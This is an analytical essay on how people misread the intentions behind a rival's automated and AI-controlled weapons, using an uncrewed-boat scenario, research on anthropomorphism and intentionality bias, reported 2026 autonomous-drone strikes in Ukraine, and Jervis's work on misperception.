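# How People Misread the Intentions Behind an Adversary's Automated and AI Systems

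## What intent means when a machine acts

Armed forces now often face a rival's drones, uncrewed boats and missile batteries that fire partly under software control, rather than its crews. The people on the receiving end still have to judge what the other side meant, because governments respond to purposes as well as to damage. *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, a Just Security essay on signalling and artificial intelligence (AI), gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when, on its account, President Kennedy was concerned more with how far the Soviet Union was willing to go than with whether its missiles were on the island. When a machine acts, the people judging intent must first ask whether anyone on the other side chose the act at all.

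Intent here means the aim behind an act, held by a person or group with authority over that act. Suppose a warship is passing through a strait that its own state and a rival patrol. An uncrewed boat from the rival state has kept pace with it for an hour, two miles off. Then the boat turns and heads straight for the ship. The captain can see the boat's course, speed and shrinking distance on the radar, but there is nobody aboard to hail.

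### Three explanations for one turn

An officer ashore may have been watching the boat's camera feed and told it to close in, perhaps to ram the ship or only to see how the crew would react. That is an ordered act, meaning the machine did something because a person chose that act on that occasion. The captain's radio warning or shot across the bow then reaches someone who can reconsider, and a diplomatic protest reaches the chain of command that gave the order.

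In another case, nobody touched the controls. Months earlier, an official approved a rule that the boat should approach and identify any vessel within a certain distance, and the warship came within that distance. This is a delegated act, one that a machine performs under its rules or learned policy without a specific order. The intent behind it is general, since the official wanted unknown vessels inspected but never had this ship in mind. A warning shot may not reach anyone who can consider what it means, and it could even make things worse. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe a hypothetical border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and starts or recommends return fire. The captain might do better to move far enough away that the rule no longer applies,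 and to complain later about the rule itself.

In the remaining case, the rudder has stuck, or someone's jamming has given the boat a false position and it is turning to correct its course. The turn is a fault that nobody on the owning side wanted, and the owners may be as surprised as the captain. The most useful reply is to call them, ask them to recover their boat, and keep clear of it in the meantime.

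The captain can't tell from any of this whether the boat will hit the ship. A boat full of explosives does the same damage whether its rudder is broken or an officer is deliberately steering it, so the captain may have to sink it whatever the cause. (The legal test for firing first, which depends on "hostile intent", is a separate matter that belongs with air defence.) The cause matters most afterwards, when the captain's government decides whether to retaliate, protest or call the other government.

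A delegated act is hard to distinguish from a fault when the software has learned its behaviour from data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues stress brittleness, a rapid drop in an AI system's performance when it meets conditions outside its training, including differences that a person would think irrelevant. In one of their examples, a targeting model trained on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Suppose the boat's model mistakes the warship for a smuggler because of an unusual paint scheme. Nobody wanted this result, but nothing broke and nobody interfered. It makes sense to count this as a delegated act, because it follows from a policy that people put into service and will recur whenever the same conditions do, so repairing one boat would not prevent it.

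### Remotely piloted, automated, autonomous

An uncrewed system is any craft or weapon with nobody aboard, no matter how much of the work a person does. A human steers a remotely piloted system over a radio or satellite link. An automated system applies fixed rules, so that a given input produces a given response. A naval mine that explodes when a hull passes is one of the simplest examples. An autonomous system selects its own actions after activation, within limits people have set.

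Official definitions of autonomous weapons are similar, but their boundaries are unclear. The UN describes them as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States has given the UN nearly the same definition, and critics object that it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues note. It also fits the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that seeks out radars. But the Harpy's simple tracking functions behave predictably, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that weapons running on modern machine learning need a separate category. They also distrust labels such as "fully autonomous", because the same weapon can switch between waiting for human approval and acting without it, depending on the mission.

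The captain cannot tell what type of act it was from the type of machine alone. A remotely piloted boat can veer off because its link has dropped, which is a fault. An officer can tell an autonomous boat to ram that particular ship and leave the steering to software, which is an ordered act. Other acts fall in between. In an interview for UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war, called keeping a "human in the loop" "a nonsensical argument" because, he said, operators almost always come under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. If he is right, some acts that look ordered on paper are delegated in practice, because a person pressed the button only when the software recommended it.

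### Whose intent?

If a commander ordered the turn, the intent is that commander's, who might be a junior officer acting without the government's knowledge. If the decision was delegated to the boat, the captain has to look further back, to the official who approved the rule or to a designer who decided how close the boat should come because no official thought to specify it. If the turn was a malfunction, no one intended it.

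In practice, outsiders find it hard to tell these people apart. Just Security's essay argues that operators, regulators and designers merge into a collective agent called "AI", comparable to "the market" or "bureaucracy", which outsiders cannot check beforehand or easily hold to account later. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, sees the same difficulty in law. The law of war treats each attack as the result of a separate decision, and international criminal law requires human intent tied to a specific attack. A drone swarm out of contact with its operators fits neither assumption well.

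Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports and rejects an established reply that whoever deploys a weapon is responsible for what it does. This is a reasonable rule about responsibility, and may well be the best one available, but it does not answer the captain's question. A state can owe an apology and compensation for a boat that it never meant to send near the ship, and the captain's government can demand both without believing that anyone planned an attack.

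### Two misattributions

People can go wrong about a machine's intent in two quite different ways, and it is easy to run them together.

One mistake is to attribute a mind to the machine itself. The captain decides that the boat is angry, or that it has noticed the ship and wants to frighten it. This is anthropomorphism, the attribution of humanlike motives, feelings or understanding to something that is not human. It is often harmless as shorthand, and "It's trying to cut us off" may be a good forecast of where the boat will go next. It becomes a problem when the captain expects other human reactions too, such as the boat losing its nerve when a shell lands in front of it, as a helmsman might. Software doesn't feel fear, so whether the boat turns away depends on whether somebody wrote or trained a response to gunfire, and on what that response is.

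The other mistake is to assume that a leader chose the particular act. Even a captain who thinks of the boat as nothing more than a hull with a computer in it can make this mistake. A captain who says "Their admiral is testing us" is assuming a decision that the admiral may never have made. Just Security's essay says that evolution has disposed people to assume intention where there is none. Misjudging the leader is probably more likely to lead to war than misjudging the boat, which may cause a captain to handle one encounter badly. If the captain reports that the rival's leadership has ordered an attack, a government has a reason to strike back.

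### Two directions of error

In the first case, the turn was a fault or a delegated act, but the captain thinks it was ordered. The captain sinks the boat and reports an attack, and the captain's government strikes the base the boat came from. The rival's leaders know they ordered nothing, so they see an unprovoked strike on their territory and look for a motive. Each side is now responding to a decision the other never made. Specialists call this inadvertent escalation, which happens when one side's actions worsen a conflict in a way it did not expect.

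Delegation makes the error harder to correct because the accusation is partly true. Someone on the other side did put the rule into force, so it is fair to protest the rule, but not to retaliate for a planned attack when nobody planned one.

Now suppose an officer did order the turn and the captain puts it down to a malfunction. At worst, the boat hits the ship. Even if it passes harmlessly, the rival, who wanted to know what would happen if a boat came close, has learned that nothing happens and can send the next one closer. A government that knows its neighbours will forgive malfunctions also has a motive to describe its probes as malfunctions. If the captain instead excuses a delegated act as a fault, everyone agrees that the incident was regrettable, but the rule stays in force and the next ship through the strait triggers it again.

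Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, quoted in Just Security's essay, has said that "error is as important as malevolence." Which of the two an observer should fear more depends on the setting. In a war zone where explosive boats attack ships every week, a captain who assumes that an approaching boat has a stuck rudder will soon be hit, but in a peacetime strait, assuming an attack is the more dangerous mistake. The essay relies on theory and analogy, and does not describe an incident in which one government mistook a fault in another's machine for hostile intent, or the reverse.

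### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

How often the captain should suspect that an act was delegated to a machine depends on how much states delegate. An earlier study by the Washington think tank CSIS, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration, with humans still overseeing decisions to engage. McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that by September 2026 both Russia and Ukraine were fielding drones that use AI to navigate, recognise targets and guide themselves to them. Fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, though McAuliffe thought they plausibly could within a few years. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that in American practice AI may help to detect, identify or rank targets, while a human makes the final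 decision to engage.

Two reports from 2026 go further, and they rest on different kinds of evidence.

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), an account of a Ukrainian test two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to an area near Bakhmut with no link to any operator and orders, in effect, to destroy whatever they found. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware reported in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) that nobody watched the deaths happen. People later flew other drones over the site and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". In August, UNITED24 Media described Kokhanovskyy's statements as still the only evidence.

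Small Wars Journal also treated the test as a claim to verify, and added that states may start adapting to such claims long before anyone confirms them. By November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz was describing the soldiers' deaths as established fact.

The other case is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had picked its own final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that report, gives the evidence for this. The drone was one of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. They had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Officials said the computer in the drone that struck was unencrypted, so experts could read its terrain images and the code showing which targets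 it had learned to recognise.

These findings come from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones from the attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. Nvidia's confirmation identifies the hardware but not what it did in flight. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports any confirmation from Russia.

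The strike reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) was only partly the machine's doing, although headlines like that one make it sound entirely so. People chose the petrol station and ordered the drone there. They delegated the choice of target to the drone, which apparently selected propane tanks. It then failed to get round a building and blew up short of the tanks, which looks like a fault, or at least a limit of the software. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks, "Who intended those deaths?" and points out that the operators had picked a category of target and not a victim. Any single answer leaves out part of what happened. Learning even this much took wreckage, forensic work and readable code, while the captain in the strait has only a radar track and a few minutes.

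Published rules would not help the captain much either. Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets in the final stage, UNITED24 Media reports. But according to Tom's Hardware, officials at the June event spoke of talks with defence companies about loosening the ban, and Meduza cites former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

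There is no treaty to rely on. A UN arms conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one, because it works by consensus and the United States and Russia, among others, were opposed. Jurist reports that delegates instead gave a group of governmental experts until 2028 to draft a text and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding.

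## Why people see motives in machines

The captain in the strait has to judge a purpose from a moving mark on a radar screen. In a similar task in 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 30 people an animation of moving shapes and asked them what was happening. Waytz (2013) reports in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* that all but one viewer described a human drama in which the shapes had intentions and feelings.

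Heider later explained that the film, taken purely as movements, was "a chaos of juxtaposed items", but motives gave it a single structure. A viewer sees a movement with no visible cause, guesses at a goal that would explain it, and then interprets the next movement in light of that goal. The captain does the same with an hour of radar data. "It was following us and now it's attacking" is shorter than a list of bearings, and the captain can use it to predict what the boat will do next. It also feels like something the captain saw, although the radar showed only positions, and a boat with a jammed receiver could have produced the same ones.

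People seem to look harder for patterns when they feel they have lost control. In experiments by Whitson and Galinsky that Waytz describes, some participants received random feedback on a task or wrote about a time when they lacked control. Afterwards, they were more likely than other participants to see objects in pictures of fuzzy dots and stable patterns in the stock market.

### When the intentional stance predicts well

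Treating a machine as if it had a goal is often useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and he described it as a method of prediction that works whatever is going on inside the thing. You treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its position and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Suppose a warship's captain meets an uncrewed boat of a kind that a rival uses to inspect shipping. The boat has presumably detected the warship and "wants" to identify it, so it should come close enough to read the hull number and then fall back. That prediction may well be right, and the captain can make it without believing that the boat has desires.

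The intentional stance depends on the agent behaving sensibly. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* points out that people who adopt the stance assume the agent is rational, predictable and consistent. They also need to know roughly what the agent is for and what information it has, and a rival has good reason to hide both.

The intentional stance can still work when a machine has false information, as long as the observer knows about it. A captain who learns that someone is jamming satellite navigation in the strait can reason that the boat "thinks" it is two miles further west and is correcting its course. The stance fails if the rudder is stuck, because no belief or goal explains the turn. The captain then needs what Dennett called the physical stance, which means predicting from mechanics. Brittle software is in a way worse than a stuck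 rudder, because the boat still looks purposeful. If its model has misclassified the warship as a smuggler because of its paint, a captain who asks what a sensible agent would do will get the wrong answer.

Even when the forecast comes true, the captain can't tell from that whether someone ordered the approach or delegated it, since the boat would behave the same either way.

### What makes people look for a mind

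David Hume thought that people have a universal tendency to see all beings as like themselves. Waytz thinks this is overstated, because people do it much more in some conditions than in others. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) sets out a three-factor theory of those conditions.

One psychological theory gives three reasons why people anthropomorphise machines and other nonhuman things. The first is that people know more about human beings, and about themselves in particular, than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret things they understand less well. A face, a voice or a gesture prompts them to do this. The second is the need to explain and predict, which psychologists call effectance motivation. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a more recent restatement of the theory, says that people anthropomorphise more when uncertainty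 about an agent makes them anxious and when predicting it matters to them. The third is the need for company, which leads people who lack human contact to treat pets, gadgets or gods as companions.

People see motives in an enemy machine mainly because they need to explain and predict what it does. A captain facing an enemy's automated boat can't ignore it or question it, and a wrong prediction could sink the ship. The need for company plays little part, because people don't look to enemy weapons for friendship.

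Knowledge of humans is a less clear case. Much of the robot research uses machines with faces and voices. Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind* describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called iCub greeted some participants and reacted to videos with sounds of joy and awe, but ignored other participants and beeped. People who met the friendlier version were more inclined to credit the robot with thoughts and desires. An uncrewed boat does none of this, but movement alone can have some effect. Bossema, Saunders and Ben Allouch showed people an abstract robotic object and found that expressive movement made them see more intention in it, though only when its behaviour was surprising. A naval officer has also spent years reading the movements of crewed boats, and that experience is the obvious basis for interpreting an uncrewed one.

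### Unpredictable devices

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, directly tested whether the need to explain and predict things leads people to see minds in them. In one study, they asked people how often their computers malfunctioned and how far those computers seemed to have minds. People who reported more malfunctions tended to see their computers as having more of a mind. This is only a correlation, and people who think of their computer as moody may also remember more of its failures.

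The experiments are stronger evidence. In three of them, participants judged gadgets and robots that behaved either predictably or unpredictably, and attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. Brain scans also showed more activity for unpredictable devices in regions that people use when thinking about other minds. In another experiment, all participants watched videos of a robot, but the researchers paid only some of them to predict what it would do. The paid group rated the robot as more humanlike. This result is closest to the captain's position, because the payment made prediction matter more without changing what the robot did.

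If these findings carry over to weapons, observers may be most likely to look for an intention behind acts that nobody intended, because faults make machines behave unpredictably.

The machine's owners may be less inclined to see motives in it. In a 2003 study by Barrett and Johnson, which Waytz also describes, people watched an electromagnet move marbles. Participants who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those without control did so significantly more often. The rival's operators have the boat's logs and can send it commands. They may attribute the turn to a rule or a broken part, and then find it hard to believe that the captain honestly saw an attack.

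Seeing a mind in a machine also makes people feel that they understand it. Waytz and colleagues asked participants to write about animated shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot, describing two in human terms and two objectively. Participants felt better able to understand and predict the ones they had humanised. The study measured only that feeling, and Waytz says it is still unclear whether anthropomorphism gives people real mastery or just an illusion of it. A captain's confidence about what the boat wants is therefore poor evidence that the captain is right.

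### Bad outcomes and the people behind them

The error discussed so far is attributing a mind to the machine. A more dangerous error is assuming that a person chose the machine's act. Morewedge (2009) studied something closer to this second error in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*.

One researcher's first experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. Participants had to say whether their partner was a human or a computer. They said "human" more often after unusually mean offers than after unusually generous ones. This held even when the human partners had no financial stake in the game, so participants were not simply reasoning that a greedy person would keep more. In later experiments, people gambled at odds they knew were even, while an impartial participant might have been influencing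 the result. They were most likely to suspect that person's influence when they lost.

Participants blamed another person for losses more than for wins whether they had expected to win or to lose, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*. This suggests that the difference doesn't arise just because losses are more surprising and so need more explaining. Morewedge's explanation is that blaming someone else is more satisfying than blaming chance or oneself.

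The habit of seeing motives in machines may start in infancy. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* (Hamlin and Baron, 2014) found that six-month-olds attributed agency to a mechanical claw that caused a bad outcome but not to one that caused a good outcome. Experts sometimes do it too. After losing a game to the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov suspected that it had received human help.

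The captain's situation resembles Morewedge's games in that a hidden human really might be responsible, so suspecting one is not foolish. But the captain suspects one because the loss is large, and the size of a loss is usually bad evidence of intent, since a broken rudder can do as much damage as a hostile order. Still, the stakes in these experiments were small, and participants had no way to investigate. A government that can examine wreckage and call the other side has a chance to correct its first impression.

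The usual explanation for why people see motives in machines is evolutionary. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* sets out the theory of hyperactive agency detection, which holds that other people with hidden hostile intentions were among the greatest dangers our ancestors faced. It was safer to mistake a rustle in the bushes for an enemy, which wasted a little time, than to mistake an enemy for the wind, which could be fatal. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Even if it is right, it justifies only precautions that do little harm when they prove unnecessary. The captain loses little by keeping clear of the boat, but a needless strike on its base would do far more harm.

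### Do people assume that acts are intended?

Rosset (2008) argued more broadly in *It's no accident* that people assume by default that every human action is intentional, and have to think harder to see one as an accident. If so, a crew with thirty seconds to decide should see more hostile intent than a crew with ten minutes. The evidence for this claim is weaker than its popularity suggests.

Rosset gave participants sentences such as "She broke the vase" and asked whether people generally do such things on purpose or by accident. One group had 2.4 seconds for each sentence and the other had 5. *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action* (Eisenkoeck, 2019) reviews the research and reports that, for ambiguous acts that are usually accidents, the hurried group answered "on purpose" 22% of the time and the other group 15%. In another study, people who described what the ambiguous sentences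 brought to mind tended to describe deliberate acts, even for the vase sentence. In a third, people who had sorted sentences into intentional and unintentional later remembered more of the unintentional ones than people who had sorted them by pleasantness. Rosset took this as a sign that the unintentional sentences had required extra thought.

Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones*, did not find the time-pressure effect, and their participants responded more quickly and consistently to unintentional actions. Eisenkoeck points out that their sample was smaller, and that an effect did appear when they combined both kinds of ambiguous sentence. Eisenkoeck then repeated the experiment online with 294 people and found a difference of 32% against 27%.

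But the other averages in that replication suggest a duller explanation.

| Kind of act | Judged "on purpose", hurried | Judged "on purpose", unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly accidental | 12% | 5% |
| Ambiguous, usually accidental | 32% | 27% |
| Ambiguous, usually deliberate | 68% | 73% |
| Plainly deliberate | 91% | 96% |

In every row the hurried group is nearer to 50%, as you would expect if some people ran out of time and guessed. A bias towards intention should have raised all four figures, but only two rose. *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies* reached a similar conclusion about related experiments, in which hurried people seem to accept that natural things exist for a purpose. It found that hurried people accept more false explanations in general. It also found that excluding participants under the usual criteria left different kinds of people in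 the hurried and unhurried groups. Eisenkoeck also dropped more people from the hurried group, because they had missed too many sentences.

A second kind of experiment uses videos instead of sentences. Participants watch a finger strapped to a key as it moves down. The researchers tell them that either the person is pressing the key or a hidden mechanism is pulling it, but every clip shows the same movement, made by the mechanism. *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias* (Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore, 2024) found that 42 people in a laboratory judged about 62% of these movements intentional. Some of them had to remember six digits during the task, which should have hindered the extra thought that Rosset says people need to see an action as accidental. Remembering the digits made no difference to their judgments, and no reliable difference among 323 people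 tested online.

People lean modestly towards seeing intention when they can't tell whether something was deliberate. Part of that lean may come from experience, since people who press keys usually mean to type. With sentences about everyday mishaps, even hurried people chose "accident" most of the time. Observers' existing beliefs about a kind of event seem to matter more than any default. For example, a captain who has heard of several uncrewed boats breaking down that month is likely to think of a breakdown. These studies give no good reason to think that being busy, in itself, makes a crew see hostile purpose.

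### Harmful side effects in war

Whether an outcome is good or bad has a much larger influence on whether people judge it to be intentional. This is called the Knobe effect, after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. When people read about a company policy that will harm the environment as a side effect, they tend to say the harm was intentional. When the side effect is a benefit, they are less likely to say the company intended it.

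*Inferring Intentions from Consequences* tested the effect in a wartime setting with a survey experiment. Its 783 online respondents read about Alex, an American commander in Iraq who finds an insurgent weapons facility. In one version, Alex's team warns that destroying it will also kill civilians whom the insurgents are holding captive. Alex replies, "I don't care. I just want to get rid of the weapons", and orders the operation, and the civilians die. Another version is the same except that the operation will save the captives. Other respondents read about a UNESCO heritage site that the operation would either destroy or protect. The experiment also varied the scale, for example by setting the number of civilians at 13 or 132.

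Across these versions, about 79% of respondents said Alex caused the harmful side effect intentionally, while about 36% said so of the helpful one, even though Alex's stated attitude was the same in both. A sample of 328 students showed the same pattern. In the main sample, people who thought the order more immoral were also more likely to call its side effect intentional.

Researchers disagree about what this means. Some think feeling or bias distorts a judgement that should be about Alex's mind. Another view, which Knobe has defended, is that calling something intentional is partly a way of blaming someone, and that respondents are using the word correctly. Quillien and German's *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* offers a third account, in which an outcome counts as intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it or wanted to avoid it. Alex could have saved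 the captives by caring more about them, so on this account their deaths plausibly count as intentional.

The dispute matters less to the respondents, who had read exactly what Alex thought, than to a government that hears their verdict. To a government, "they killed our people intentionally" sounds like a claim about what the enemy is trying to do, and therefore about what it will do next. *Inferring Intentions from Consequences* warns that such a verdict on an accident could start a cycle of retaliation. The asymmetry also means that people give a rival little credit for restraint. If a rival programs its boats to stop well short of any crewed ship, a ship's captain may attribute the safe passage to luck.

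Alex resembles an official who approves a rule for a machine, knowing that the machine will sometimes hit the wrong thing. The operators who sent a drone to find its own target in Zaporizhzhia were in roughly that position, whatever they expected, and most Ukrainians would probably call the three deaths intentional. The experiment is less informative about faults, which nobody foresees or accepts in advance. It also asked about an officer from the respondents' own country. People might well judge an enemy more harshly, but the survey did not test that.

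### Soldiers and the machines beside them

In *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (2023), James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, applies the three-factor theory to armed forces. He argues that soldiers will anthropomorphise the AI systems that fight alongside them, perhaps especially strongly. They will know enough about these systems to find human comparisons natural. They will badly need to predict machines whose learned behaviour is hard to follow. And they will often be isolated and depend on the rest of the team to survive.

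Johnson expects some benefits, such as easier cooperation, but is mostly worried. Soldiers may mistake a machine's speed and accuracy for tactical competence and trust it too far. They may feel less responsible for what the team does, and use the machine as a scapegoat when something fails. They might even come to care more about a robot team-mate than about the people on the other side. Johnson thinks such misplaced trust could help lower the threshold for war and make accidental war more likely.

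Nearly all of this concerns soldiers' own machines, and it would be a mistake to assume it applies equally to an enemy's. Soldiers become attached to bomb-disposal robots largely because they need company, and an enemy's automated boat does not meet that need. But Johnson lists perceived threat among the conditions that make anthropomorphism more likely, which is consistent with the experiments on prediction. He also observes that a fighter's state of mind is easier to read at close quarters than when the fighter acts through a drone, because the drone hides the body.

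He suggests that designers could exploit this habit by training a combat drone to suppress humanlike cues or to display them deceptively. For instance, a rival could program a boat to slow and swerve as it approaches a ship, as a nervous helmsman would, so that the ship's captain holds fire and waits for it to turn away. The captain could be fooled even while knowing that the boat was uncrewed.

Johnson calls much of his discussion "conceptual and speculative" because few unclassified studies of military teams exist and much of the technology is new. He relies mainly on civilian research. He describes the evidence that anthropomorphism leads to riskier behaviour and accidents as "anecdotal", and he does not think it justifies banning humanlike design. His article is best read as a set of hypotheses to test on soldiers.

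### Is it only a manner of speaking?

A sceptic could accept most of these findings and still argue that talking about a machine's motives doesn't affect anyone's decisions. Sailors call a ship "she" without believing that it has a mind, and "the drone wants to get past us" may be similar shorthand. Many of the studies above can't settle this, because ticking a box to say that a robot has intentions is also a way of talking.

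Brain scans show that people think about unpredictable gadgets somewhat as they think about people. Epley, quoted in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, says the scans suggest that seeing a mind in a thing "may not be mere metaphor". They don't show that people act differently as a result. Waytz cites two studies of forecasts, which are closer to decisions. In these studies, describing the stock market in human terms made people think its trends more likely to continue. By the same logic, a captain who says that the boat wants to reach the ship may be too sure that it will keep coming, when a fault could make it wander off.

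Studies of how people treat machines give the sceptic some support. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) showed people a small humanoid robot failing at tasks. When the failure looked like a lack of effort rather than ability, observers attributed more agency to the robot and, to a lesser extent, more responsibility. But their emotional and behavioural responses differed from those people show towards a human who doesn't try. *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, by de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, reports earlier findings that people make different decisions with a computer than with a human, and that brain regions used for thinking about minds are less active with a computer. Feelings may differ less than choices, since Jessup, Alarcon and colleagues had 97 people play an investment game with a human or a robot partner and found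 no difference in their emotions.

PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes the largest of these studies, by Fabian Dvorak of the University of Konstanz and a team of economists. More than 3,000 people played five kinds of two-player game for real money, with an AI making some of the choices that affected other people's earnings. Trust fell when players knew an AI was involved.

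So people who know they are dealing with a machine do not simply treat it as a person, even if they talk as though it were one. The sceptic may be largely right about whether the captain thinks the boat has a mind. But the same results make the other misattribution, believing that a human chose the turn, look more serious. That belief matters a great deal if people act differently when they think a human is making the choices, and Morewedge's experiments suggest that a bad outcome pushes people towards it. No one in these studies faced an enemy or a weapon, and none of the studies compared the decisions of people who say "it wants to" with those of people who say "it's programmed to".

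The wording could also mislead people who weren't there, though this too is untested. "It's trying to ram us" is clear on the bridge, where everyone can see the boat. An official who later reads the same words in a report has to work out who was trying, and may well decide it was the rival's navy.

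## How rivals infer intent from behaviour, and what automation changes

An official who reads the captain's report will compare it with other evidence, such as what the rival's government has said, where its ships are and what it did last year. Some of that evidence is easy to fake. The American political scientist Robert Jervis dealt with this problem in his 1970 book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, by separating signals from indices. Snyder's 2000 profile, *Robert Jervis*, explains that a signal is something a state can easily produce, whether or not it is true. An index is behaviour that is too hard to fake, or too much a part of what the state is.

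If the rival's foreign ministry announces that its boats are only inspecting traffic, that is a signal, and a government planning an attack would announce the same thing. If the rival's navy has sent most of its crews on leave, that is closer to an index, because a government about to fight would need them. Snyder matches signals to what scholars now call "cheap talk" and indices to what they call "costly signals".

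Automation changes what observers can learn from some indices. When a helmsman turns away 200 metres from a warship, observers learn something about how much danger that crew will accept, whereas the same turn by software reflects a setting that somebody can change before the next patrol. The automated boat's behaviour is good evidence of the rule it is running today, but weaker evidence of what the rival's government will do in a crisis.

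### The rival as a single planner

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis set out fourteen ways governments tend to misjudge each other. The ninth is that they see others' behaviour as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". Officials know their own government from the inside, including its quarrels, muddles and subordinates who ignore instructions. They see only what a rival government finally does, so they construct a rational plan that would explain it, although they know no such plan could explain their own policies. Jervis found reports of the same habit outside diplomacy. Unions and employers each tend to believe the other side's head office controls everything, and Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tend to see the other party as more disciplined.

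In the late 1880s, this worsened a dispute between Washington and Berlin over Samoa. The two governments were trying to reach a settlement while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so both became more suspicious.

Equipment, like people, can give an adversary the wrong idea of a state's intentions. For the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to limit what they bombed. Jervis, drawing on George Quester's history, explains that this attempt failed partly because each side thought its limits, and its reasons for any exceptions, were as clear to the enemy as to itself. It also failed because neither side could bomb as accurately as it believed, so neither understood what its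 own raids were doing on the ground. Of Jervis's examples, this is the closest to a drone straying without its owners' knowledge.

Another of his hypotheses is that a government harmed by another state's action tends to believe that the other state meant to harm it. Psychologists have found a similar tendency in how people judge bad outcomes and harmful side effects, but a leader who draws this conclusion may be able to respond with military force.

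Jervis called these ideas hypotheses and supported them with historical cases and laboratory studies, not with a count of how often governments misread each other. Twenty years later, Jervis (1988) wrote in *War and Misperception* that wars and misperceptions are both too varied to allow a definitive conclusion about how one affects the other. He also accepted that suspicion can be sensible when a government thinks that trusting an aggressor would do it much more harm than suspecting a harmless neighbour.

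### Does automation make this error worse?

None of these works tests the question, so the answer has to come from argument.

One reason to expect a stronger error is that fewer people can be blamed for what an uncrewed boat does. A foreign official can suspect a reckless captain when a crewed boat behaves badly. If nobody is aboard, an official who believes that computers do what they are told may attribute the behaviour directly to the admiral.

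Machines that share software also behave alike. If six boats all turn towards a ship at exactly the same distance, they look like a well-drilled squadron, and an observer may wrongly infer that a commander ordered them to approach that ship. The similarity does reflect central design, since a single office probably approved the program for all six, but that office made its decision months ago and may know nothing about this ship.

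The people who wrote the rule may not foresee the problem. Jervis suggests that people who spend a long time on a plan tend to think its message will be obvious to others. Officials who have argued for a year about how close an inspection boat should come may assume that any foreign captain will recognise an inspection.

Computer failures, however, are familiar to almost everyone, whereas a minister in Berlin might not have considered that a consul in Samoa was acting on his own. Jervis distinguishes between observers who lack a concept, those who have it but doubt that anything real fits it, and those who accept it but don't think it applies to the present case. Other things being equal, the last group should change their minds most easily. Most officials are probably in that group when it comes to faults, but many may be in the first when it comes to delegated acts, because they have no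 ready category for a boat that worked perfectly and did something nobody ordered.

Experience could supply the missing category. Jervis cites an experiment in which Bruner and Postman showed people miscoloured playing cards, such as red spades. People needed a long look to identify the first one correctly, but recognised later ones much faster. A government that has once traced an incident to a rule may consider that explanation sooner next time. Training can be less helpful. In another study Jervis describes, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Air-defence officers who have spent years preparing for raids may likewise be more likely to interpret ambiguous activity as a raid.

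So automation may well weaken the error when a machine has plainly broken down, and strengthen it when the machine has done exactly what it was programmed to do.

### When a costly act proves something

A state that wants a rival to back down has a reason to exaggerate how far it will go. The rival knows this and discounts what it hears. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* calls costly signalling the most famous solution to this problem. A state that is ready to fight takes on a burden that a bluffing state would probably avoid, which helps the rival tell them apart.

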